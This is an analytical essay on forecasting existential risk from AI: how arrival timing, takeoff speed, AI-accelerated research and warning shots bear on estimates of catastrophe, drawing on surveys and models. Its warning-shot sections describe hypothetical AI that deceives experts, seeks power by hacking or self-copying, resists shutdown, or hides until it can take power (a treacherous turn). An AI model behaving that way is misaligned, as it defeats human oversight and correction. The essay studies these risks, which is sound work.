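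Even if later arrival is safer, it isn't necessarily better for people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and argues that existing people should often accept a high chance of catastrophe. Under many settings of its models, which allow for safety progress, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The paper is about how much risk is worth taking. It doesn't address which date would minimise existential risk, so it isn't evidence against risk falling with later arrival.

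### Bates's race between catastrophe and alignment

A fixed chain of steps like Carlsmith's can estimate whether a catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't account for events that could prevent it along the way. In a second essay, Bates replaced the chain with a race, in which an AI catastrophe happens only if it comes before a solution to alignment and before any other catastrophe that would make it irrelevant. This change lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

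The model fixes the probability of each step at its average from Bates's 2022 survey. It then simulates thousands of worlds, drawing dates for each from the survey's answers. If the steps in a world lead to catastrophe, the model checks whether alignment was solved or another disaster happened first. In every world, AGI arrives by 2070, and the risk falls to zero once alignment is solved.

Respondents' median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, alignment is always solved a few years too late. But the dates vary so much that alignment is often solved first.

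The chance that people solve alignment before a catastrophe would occur depends on whether the two dates are correlated. Suppose that without alignment there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, equally likely to come in 2045 or 2065, and that people are equally likely to solve alignment in 2050 or 2070.

| How the two dates are related | Chance that alignment comes first | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
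| Early with early, late with late | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 25% | 7.5% |
| Early with late, late with early | 50% | 5% |

The first row is plausible if more capable AI speeds up alignment research, so that alignment is solved sooner when powerful AI arrives sooner. The last row fits a world where alignment is either easy or hard, and an early catastrophe is more likely if it is hard.

As in the first essay, drawing answers at random separates each person's date for alignment from their date for catastrophe. About 20% of survey respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe. If alignment prevented that share of catastrophes, the 9.8% would fall to 7.8%. The comparison is rough because a single date leaves out each person's uncertainty, but it suggests that keeping each person's answers together might have made the fall smaller.

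The fall also overstates how much safer humanity is. In the model, other disasters, such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, replace quite a lot of the missing risk because they happen before AI can cause a catastrophe.

In the race model, delaying the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe, because people have longer to solve alignment. This is a larger proportional fall than Lifland's but a much smaller one than McAleese's, whose straight line would take the risk from 48% to 2% over the same years. Bates also estimates that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, but has little confidence in that figure.

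### A 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

A more recent survey, from February 2026, covered both timelines and risk. The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The risk question didn't mention AI, so the 25% may include risk from other causes.

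The organisers report a correlation of −0.25 between a person's AGI date and their estimate of the risk, so people who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher risks. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the correlation could be much stronger or close to zero. The middle half of the dates fall between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The standard deviation for risk is 24 points. On these figures, people who expect AGI one year earlier give a risk about one and a half points higher on average. Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variance in risk.

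The correlation can't replace Lifland's five risks. Each person gave one overall probability, so the survey doesn't show how they would change it if AGI came earlier or later than they expect. The −0.25 also can't go directly into the covariance identity, which requires each person's probability that AGI arrives by a given date and their risk if it does.

Respondents' spending preferences also suggested that the two beliefs are linked. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

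One attendee objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and that the meeting's reading list included memos promoting some of those ideas. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Every date in the survey falls between 2027 and 2045, and a range this narrow usually weakens a correlation.

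Selection could even reverse a correlation. Suppose that in a wider population, half of the people expect AGI early and half late, half of each group thinks the risk is high, and people join the field if they expect AGI early or think the risk is high. Everyone in the field who expects AGI late then thinks the risk is high, compared with half of those who expect it early. Later dates would go with higher risk in the field, though the two beliefs are unrelated in the wider population. If the summit's attendees joined the field for reasons like these, the link between early dates and high risk may be stronger among people in general than the survey suggests. But the link may be weaker than the survey suggests if the organisers favoured people who hold both beliefs and also invited a few critics who hold neither.

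## Takeoff speed in models that simulate it together with timelines

An early arrival might be more dangerous partly because it might come with a faster takeoff. A fast takeoff gives developers less time to notice that a system is misbehaving, test a fix and check that the fix still works on the next system, and it gives governments less time to pass laws or negotiate. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. He thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushes.

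Early arrival raises the risk in this way only if it tends to come with a fast takeoff. Two models help check this because they calculate the arrival date and the takeoff speed from the same inputs.

### Davidson's model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. It weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations would find automating them profitable and could do it within a year. The definition concerns what AI could do, so people who expect its effects on society to be slow could still accept a short takeoff in this sense.

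The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train the largest AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = algorithm quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version of the model, human investment alone roughly triples effective compute each year, so takeoff takes about eight years. In the full model, AI also speeds up research and economic growth, and takeoff takes about five years. Across 10,000 simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, the median takeoff time is about three years.

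Several inputs affect both the arrival date and the length of takeoff:

- the training requirement, which is how much effective compute AGI needs
- the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation
- how fast spending on chips, training and research grows
- how much progress extra research brings
- how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
- how far giving a system more time to think can replace a larger training run

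Davidson chose the correlations between these inputs by judgment. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson assumes a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI spending. He also assumes medium correlations, so that when AGI is easier to develop, the gap tends to be smaller and spending tends to grow faster. He suspects that he made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme results too common. But the simulations never draw an input from outside its chosen range, which makes extreme results rarer.

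Timelines and takeoff speed are also linked because the simulation rejects any combination of inputs that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. If AGI needs little effective compute, a wide gap would mean that existing systems were already close to 20% automation, so mostly narrow gaps remain. This check alone lowers the median gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000.

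Davidson ran the simulations twice, with different assumptions about how much effective compute AGI needs.

| | Higher training requirement | Lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ |
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Takeoff length, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff length, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
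| Takeoff length, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

(The takeoff lengths assume full automation by 2100.)

If AGI is easier to build, the median date comes nine or ten years earlier and takeoff is about 40% shorter. The chance that takeoff lasts less than a year roughly doubles, from about 15% to about 30%. Davidson gives two reasons for the shorter takeoff. First, if AGI is not far beyond existing systems, the gap can't be wide. Second, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can speed up a lot just by using a larger share.

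The size of the gap has the opposite effect. For a given training requirement, a wider gap means that AI becomes useful in research sooner. AGI then arrives earlier, but takeoff lasts longer. A simplified version of the model shows why the correlations matter. Let d be the arrival date before allowing for help from AI, and let g be the gap in factors of ten. Suppose each extra factor of ten brings AGI forward by a years and makes takeoff c years longer:

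arrival date = d − a × g

takeoff length = c × g

covariance of the two = c × (covariance of d and g − a × variance of g)

If d and g are independent, the covariance is negative and early arrivals have slower takeoffs. If the standard deviations of d and g are 15 years and 1.5, and a is three years, early arrivals have faster takeoffs only when the correlation between d and g is above 0.3. The real model also includes the effect of using a larger share of chips, which favours a fast takeoff after an early arrival even without this correlation. But some of the link between early arrival and fast takeoff in Davidson's results comes from a correlation that he chose and now suspects is too strong.

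### The AI Futures Project's model

Davidson's dates are now outdated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), which introduces the AI Futures Project's own model, notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, Davidson's model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's model begins with an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company. AI then has to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing which directions and experiments to pursue. The model ends with superintelligence, which is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and a typical professional.

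The shared inputs include computing power for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, how much AI speeds up coding, how quickly its research taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Lifland and Kokotajlo each supply their own values, some based on data and the rest on intuitive guesses.

Takeoff speed depends heavily on whether AI's effect on research accelerates. Imagine that AI already does all the research and that only its research taste improves. Let b be the time it takes to double the speed of research again, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes t months, n doublings take:

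t × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about ten months when b is 0.7, but six and a half years when b is 1.2. With Lifland's median inputs, b is about 1.2, though it is below 1 in 38% of his simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoffs in the model are faster than this formula implies, because computing power keeps growing and coding automation also helps.

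In this model too, simulations with early arrivals have faster takeoffs. A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder. Of the simulations that reach it in 2027, 35% have b below 0.7, about twice the share among all simulations. If the 2027 simulations made up a tenth of the total, the share among the rest would be 15%.

This link has two causes. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the coding milestone, which would link timelines and takeoff speed even if all the inputs were independent. The modellers also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The difference between 35% and 17% combines both effects, and rerunning the model without the specified correlation would separate them.

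In its latest update, the AI Futures Project gives most weight to a different way of forecasting the automated coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current speed-up of 2 times, an excess over 1 that doubles every five months, and 20 times as the level for an automated coder. A simple extrapolation gives:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = about 21 months

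The earlier method extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and it was very sensitive to whether that trend was speeding up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the original model because changing one of its 33 inputs, which controls whether the trend speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The new method depends much less on that input.

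The same update also makes takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new system before better algorithms take effect. Yet the group's overall timelines became slightly shorter. So new information can lead a forecaster to expect both earlier AI and a slower takeoff, even though the simulations link early arrival with fast takeoff.

### Does early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

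OpenAI took the opposite view in its February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many people at the company thought that short timelines and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination. They argued that short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that developers could use as soon as they found a way to build AGI.

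Kokotajlo isn't sure either that his group's model is right about the direction of the relationship between timelines and takeoff speed. Part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because a vast amount of computing power will have accumulated by then. The first methods to reach AGI would probably also use that computing power inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

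OpenAI and Davidson both argue from unused computing power, but they measure it differently. OpenAI considers the total number of chips, which is smaller if AGI comes early. Davidson considers the share of chips used by the largest training run, which has more room to grow if AGI comes early. In 2023 he estimated that developers could still increase this share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 only a factor of 10 to 100 would remain. If AGI comes early, developers could therefore have fewer chips and still be able to scale up training runs faster.

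They also partly address different questions. In Davidson's model, early arrival is a sign that AGI was easy to build, and AGI that is easy to build tends to have a fast takeoff. A company that brings AGI forward by working harder doesn't make AGI easier to build, so it might get the slower takeoff that OpenAI hoped for even if early arrivals generally have faster ones. But the company would have to avoid speeding up chip production too, since otherwise the stock of chips might be as large when AGI arrives as it would have been later.

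For anyone who is only forecasting, whether a late arrival of AGI makes a fast takeoff more or less likely depends on the reason for the delay. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance if AGI comes early. If AGI comes late, the chance is 60% if developers had plenty of chips but lacked an important idea, and 20% if every improvement was difficult and expensive. When these two explanations are equally likely, the chance of a fast takeoff is 40% whether AGI is early or late. If expensive improvements are three times as likely to be the explanation, the chance after a late arrival falls to 30%. If the missing idea is three times as likely, it rises to 50%.

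An early arrival of AGI could also be followed by a slow takeoff. Alexander lists computing shortages and the limits of current methods as reasons AGI might come late, but also thinks they might become serious only after AGI exists. On balance, early arrival is probably some evidence for a fast takeoff, because easy AI research would cause both. But the models don't provide strong independent support for this link, since it was partly built into their assumptions.

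### METR's evidence from Anthropic

Both models take the effect of AI on AI research as an input, and there is now some direct evidence about it. Staff from the testing organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They examined data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

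Both figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts progress on the main benchmark since October 2025 at 1.9 times its previous speed (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

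If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because their work is only one of the inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, reasons that algorithms must then be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, labour must have sped up by the square of this, or four to nine times. Her rough estimate is ten times, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

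That would be a large change to the AI Futures Project's inputs. Raising Kokotajlo's speed-up from 2 times to 10 times in the simple extrapolation, with everything else unchanged, shortens the wait for an automated coder from 21 months to about five. But Cotra's figure covers all of a researcher's work, while Kokotajlo's covers only coding, so they aren't directly interchangeable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. One model that he uses is:

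software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, twice as much labour is enough, and Cotra's estimate of the speed-up would be too high.

The disagreement affects takeoff speed more than the arrival date. Progress has been fast under either explanation, which is a reason to expect AI sooner. But if much of the acceleration came from extra computing power, a takeoff lasting only months would be harder to sustain, because new chips and data centres take time to build. If AI labour caused most of it, further improvements in AI could keep speeding up research with the same chips. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This makes a fast takeoff more plausible, but the assessment doesn't measure b, which describes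 what happens after AI has taken over all the research. It also provides much less evidence about open-ended work, where research taste probably matters most.

### From takeoff speed to catastrophe

Neither model estimates the chance of catastrophe. Davidson's can predict when AI could automate 30% of research and development, for example, but he says that it can't predict when AI would kill everyone if it weren't aligned. A forecaster has to add separate estimates of the risk for each takeoff speed:

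P(catastrophe | date) = P(fast | date) × P(catastrophe | fast, date) + P(slow | date) × P(catastrophe | slow, date)

As a rough illustration, suppose the risk is 40% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one, whatever the arrival date. The 20-point difference comes from Alexander's comparison of alignment teams. If we count only simulations with b below 0.7 as fast, the AI Futures Project's figures give a 35% chance of a fast takeoff for arrivals in 2027 and 17% overall. The risk is then 27% for a 2027 arrival and 23.4% overall, so the link between arrival date and takeoff speed adds 3.6 percentage points to the risk for 2027.

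The true effect could be smaller, because Alexander's 20 points also reflect the team's quality and computing power. It could also be larger, because even a takeoff of several years may leave little time to respond. Davidson thinks that AI capable of giving a clear warning will probably appear after the 20% automation mark, and that AI capable of killing everyone will probably appear before the 100% mark. A three-year takeoff might therefore leave only about a year between the two.

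The 3.6 points shouldn't be added to risks like Lifland's, which already depend on the arrival date. His 60% for an arrival between 2025 and 2030 should already include the chance of a fast takeoff, so adding the points would count that chance twice.

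## Warning shots: two studies that point in opposite directions

A warning shot can raise an estimate of catastrophe, because it is evidence that AI is dangerous, or lower it, because it may frighten people into acting on the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about warning shots in two studies with overlapping participants and got opposite answers. In one study, a handful of AI experts thought one kind of warning shot would nearly double the risk of extinction. In the other, a collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters, the concerned group gave a lower risk if a series of worsening AI disasters happened than if it didn't.

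### The conditional trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events from which forecasters would learn the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram that links earlier events to a final outcome and shows how much each event would change the outcome's probability.

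The team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Interviewers usually asked for events that had at least a 10% chance and would raise the person's estimate a lot. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team used their answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list for a more careful survey. Those eight superforecasters and 11 experts took the survey. Each expert saw only three or six questions, so each question has answers from just four to six experts.

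McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average, in either direction. If p is the current estimate of the risk and q is the new one, the size of the change is:

D(q) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it grows as the estimate moves up or down. Weighting the two possible changes by their probabilities gives:

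value of information = P(event) × D(estimate if it happens) + P(no event) × D(estimate if it doesn't)

Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be most valuable, and is worth −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), where p is a person's current estimate of its probability. The team divides by this maximum to compare people who start from very different estimates.

For example, one superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They gave a particular warning shot a 0.5% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 10% if it did. Worlds with the warning shot therefore account for half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the risk without one is about 0.05%. The formula gives 25% of the maximum, which is very high for a single question.

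Interview questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because most of them had already been screened with the same superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen only for popularity. The one person's 25% also accounts for more than a third of the interview questions' average score.

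### Warning shots that raised the risk

That 25% came from a question about an "administrative disempowerment" warning shot, in which AI systems shut many people in some country out of an important part of life by 2030. Any one of five conditions is enough. For example, AI systems could cut off at least 1% of the population from much of their money for a year, stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.

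The survey included two other warning shots. In one, a costly incident leads developers or experts to conclude that a top company's AI behaved deceptively. In the other, developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it has sought power, for example by hacking, manipulating people or copying itself.

| Warning shot | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
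|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 16% | 13.4 |
| Deceptive AI, by 2030 | 66% | 1.1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 38% | 2.4 |

(Five experts and eight superforecasters answered each question. All figures are averages.)

The 11 experts' average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, so an administrative warning shot would raise it to about 32%. The study's diagram shows this as more than twice the risk without such an event. The power-seeking warning shot would raise the estimate to 24%, and it would fall to 10% if no such event happened by 2050.

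A world without power-seeking incidents by 2050 might be safe because developers have solved alignment, or because AI never became capable enough to cause trouble. The superforecasters seem to have applied the second explanation to another question. They would lower their estimates slightly if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, probably because such a world is more likely to have no AGI at all than to have only misaligned AGI. So a warning shot may change forecasters' estimates partly because it is evidence about timelines.

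The averages in the table are also easy to misread. The superforecasters' 13.4 comes almost entirely from one person who would raise their estimate a hundredfold. The other seven averaged about 1; three of them would not change their estimate and one would lower it. Among the experts, too, one person gave the administrative warning shot only a 5% chance but would triple their estimate if it happened.

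If a single expert had given the average answers (17%, 37% and 1.9), the question would have had about 10% of the maximum value of information. The experts' actual average was 1.3%, so large updates and high probabilities must have come mostly from different people. This is partly unavoidable, because someone who thinks an event is 50% likely can at most double their estimate when it happens.

The superforecasters also estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of four events: the administrative warning shot, the power-seeking warning shot, AI causing over a million deaths with an ineffective response, and experts judging that cheap extinction-level pathogens will be feasible. The risk was 10.7 times the average if all four happened and 0.3 times the average if none did. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each combination, averaged their estimates of the risk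 in it, and then multiplied the two averages, which gave a total risk of 0.94%. The seven respondents' own estimates of the total seem to average only about 0.8%. The difference would arise if respondents who thought a dangerous combination was more likely also tended to see less risk in it. This is the same covariance as in the panel of two, but negative, so multiplying the averages makes the total too high.

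### The same question, asked twice

The collaboration's "escalating warning shots" question required two AI disasters by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and be about ten times as bad. Participants first spent about ten minutes on the question, then about an hour on a version with some clarifications. The table gives the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report for both versions and three related questions.

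| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Skeptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| A single warning shot | 17% | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
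| AI shows it can deceive experts for a long time | 15% | 18% | 21.3% | 0.22% | 0.10% |

In the ten-minute version of the study, the concerned group put the risk higher if escalating disasters happened. In the one-hour version of the same study, they put it lower. The experts in the conditional trees study made no forecast about escalating disasters, but both studies included nearly the same shutdown question, and in both the risk was higher if the event happened.

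The one-hour answer probably deserves more weight, because participants had time to think about how people would react. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk after escalating disasters at 37% if society responds badly and 12% if it responds well. The forecaster will answer 37% if they don't think about a good response, but 17% if they give it an 80% chance. But the reversal could be mostly noise, because each group had only 11 members and one or two people changing their minds can move a median a long way.

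### Checking a conditional forecast

As with the METR question, a coherent forecaster's risks with and without an event, weighted by probability, must average to their overall risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant with an overall risk of 25%. This person thinks some event has a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

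The event in this example is very good news, and its value of information is about 5% of the maximum. For half of the concerned participants, the most informative question in the study was about this useful or more.

The check also means that if an event would lower someone's estimate, its absence has to raise it. The concerned group's one-hour medians don't fit this rule. Their median overall risk was 25%, but the medians were 17% if the disasters happened and 23.4% if they didn't, and no weighted average of 17% and 23.4% can reach 25%. The three medians can come from different people, so the participants could all have been coherent. But for the same reason, the table can't show how many of the concerned participants would lower their estimates after a warning shot.

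Imagine a person who puts the overall risk at 25% and the chance of the disasters at 5%. If the disasters would lower their risk estimate to 17%, then a coherent estimate without the disasters would be only 25.4%. The absence of a rare event barely changes an estimate, even if the event itself would change it a lot in either direction.

### The authors' explanations

When FRI announced the conditional trees study online, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts were so confident that a warning shot would increase the risk. He thought it was far from obvious whether the evidence of danger would outweigh the effect on AI leaders, policymakers and the public. Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) replied with three considerations in the announcement's discussion thread, *Conditional Trees*.

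Only four to six experts answered each question, so chance could easily explain a difference between the groups. Suppose that six of the 11 experts would lower their estimates after an administrative warning shot and five would raise them. If five of the 11 were picked at random, there would still be a 39% chance that most of those five would raise their estimates.

They also suggested that experts might not expect this kind of warning shot to prompt a useful response, or might think it would be particularly hard to recover from. The question's wording supports this. The expert who proposed the event described a harmful lockout followed by an insufficient response, such as a poor workaround or "security theater". The final question leaves out the response, but four of its five conditions require the lockout to last at least three months or a year. A lockout that people noticed and fixed within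 a few weeks usually wouldn't count, so the question still selects worlds where society has responded badly.

This doesn't fully explain the contrast with the collaboration. A second, larger disaster within three years also suggests that the response to the first one failed, so escalating disasters should have looked worse than a single one. They did in the ten-minute answers, at 37% against 32%, but not in the one-hour answer. However, the damage thresholds allow for fairly mild cases, such as two expensive software failures that kill no one. Those might alarm governments without showing that AI would deliberately harm people.

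Tegan and colleagues' third consideration was the collaboration itself, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with the experts. They said the concerned group's estimate would be lower after escalating warning shots, mostly for Aldred's reasons. The studies might differ because of the wording, or because the few people who happened to get the administrative question expected society to respond badly. But Tegan and colleagues' description of the concerned group fits only the one-hour forecast. The ten-minute forecast, which they didn't mention, suggests that the same people can give opposite answers to nearly identical wording.

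More forecasts would help with the small samples, and FRI has put several of the questions on the public platforms Manifold and Metaculus. But people who bet on extinction can't collect their winnings if they are right, and the extinction questions won't be settled until 2100. The questions about whether warning shots will happen have deadlines of 2030 or 2050, so public forecasts should be more useful for estimating how likely warning shots are than how they would change the risk.

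### Separating evidence from response

An invented example shows how the two effects of a warning shot combine. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, or much less dangerous, with a 5% risk, so the overall risk is 22.5%. A warning shot has a 60% chance of happening if AI is very dangerous and a 20% chance if it is less dangerous. At first, suppose also that nobody responds to it.

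A warning shot raises the probability that AI is very dangerous from 50% to 75%, and its absence lowers it to 33%. The risks are then:

after a warning shot: 75% × 40% + 25% × 5% = 31.25%

without one: 33.3% × 40% + 66.7% × 5% = 16.7%

Now suppose people do respond, and their response reduces the risk by the same proportion in both kinds of world. A warning shot is then good news only if the response cuts the risk from 31.25% to below 16.7%, a reduction of about 47%. Getting below the original 22.5% isn't enough, because a forecaster who expects people to respond should already have an overall estimate lower than that.

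A smaller response can still be valuable. If it cuts the risk by 30%, the risk falls from 40% to 28% in the dangerous worlds and from 5% to 3.5% in the safer ones. Yet the overall risk after a warning shot is 21.9%, compared with 16.7% without one. Someone who sees a warning shot should therefore be more worried than someone who doesn't, even though the warning shot has helped. The same distinction between observing an event and causing it applies to arrival dates. If researchers arranged a convincing public demonstration of a dangerous ability, it could produce the response without being evidence that the world is unusually dangerous.

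Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have estimated the effect of the event alone or also considered what it would reveal about the world. Based on the written explanations, they think most participants did the latter. The lower one-hour estimate therefore means that, for the median concerned participant, society's response to the event lowered the risk more than the evidence from the event raised it, which is a stronger claim than that warning shots help.

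### How large a response is plausible?

The collaboration's policy questions give a rough idea of how much the concerned group thought a response could achieve.

| Response by 2030 | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22.2% | 23% lower |
| The US adopts at least five of 12 proposed AI policies | 18% | 27.8% | 35% lower |
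| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 59% lower |

(All figures are medians for the concerned group.)

In the invented example, only the pause would reduce the risk enough, and the median concerned participant gave it a 5% chance. A warning shot would make a pause more likely, but the average effect of all possible responses is what matters. If one warning shot in three leads to a pause that cuts the risk by 59%, and the others lead to no reduction, the average reduction is about 20%.

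The differences in the table also combine the effects of the policies with what their adoption implies about the world. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, strict regulation might be a sign that AI has become alarming, in which case the figures understate how much good the policies do. But a world whose governments can agree on a pause is probably more competent in other ways too, so the figures could also overstate the policies' benefit.

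### The same event can be good news for one person and bad news for another

In the one-hour forecast, escalating disasters would lower the concerned group's median estimate and multiply the skeptics' by 13. This could happen even if the groups agreed on how often warning shots occur in each kind of world and how much the response would help, and differed only in how dangerous they already think AI is.

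In the earlier example, suppose a response cuts the risk by 20%. One forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that AI is very dangerous, and another thinks the chance is only 5%.

| Initial chance that AI is very dangerous | Risk after a warning shot, no response | Risk after a warning shot, with response | Risk without a warning shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.4% | 31.5% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 5.9% |

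The first forecaster was already nearly certain of the danger, so they learn very little from a warning shot. The response to it only has to cut the risk by 7% for the warning shot to leave them less worried. The second forecaster learns a lot, so the response would have to cut the risk by 40%. If it cuts the risk by 20%, a warning shot makes the first forecaster less worried and the second more worried.

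This fits the reasons Rosenberg and colleagues give for the skeptics' reaction. Many skeptics expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of harm, so two escalating disasters would prove them wrong on both points. A participant who already expected serious harm and a weak response would have less reason to change their estimate.

It also means that averaging people's reactions to a warning shot can be misleading. If we trust both forecasters in the table equally beforehand, a warning shot is evidence about which of them to trust more. The first gives a warning shot a 58% chance and the second gives it 22%, so seeing one raises the weight on the first from 50% to 72.5%. The combined risk is then 25%, rather than the 19.7% we would get by averaging their estimates after a warning shot, 31.5% and 7.8%. If no warning shot happens, the same reasoning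 gives 16.7%. An undecided onlooker should therefore be more worried after a warning shot, even though the forecaster who was more worried initially would become less worried.

People may also imagine different events when they answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists shutdown. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while someone who doubts that AI is dangerous may picture one that barely meets the question's criteria. If both saw the same real incident, they might change their estimates by similar amounts.

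### When dangerous systems hide

So far, warning shots have been more common when AI is more dangerous. But Aldred noted that the most dangerous systems will probably be good at avoiding them. An AI that wants to take power has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, which is known as a treacherous turn.

If dangerous systems hide, a warning shot is weaker evidence of danger and can even be evidence of safety. The next table changes only one number in the original example, the chance of a warning shot if AI is very dangerous. The chance in safer worlds stays at 20%.

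| Chance of a warning shot if AI is very dangerous | Risk after a warning shot, no response | Risk without one | Response needed for good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31.25% | 16.7% | More than a 47% cut |
| 30% | 26% | 21.3% | More than an 18% cut |
| 20% | 22.5% | 22.5% | Any cut |
| 10% | 16.7% | 23.5% | None |

In the last row, seeing a warning shot lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe even if everyone ignores it, because it suggests that the systems are the less dangerous kind that gets caught. Seeing none raises the estimate slightly.

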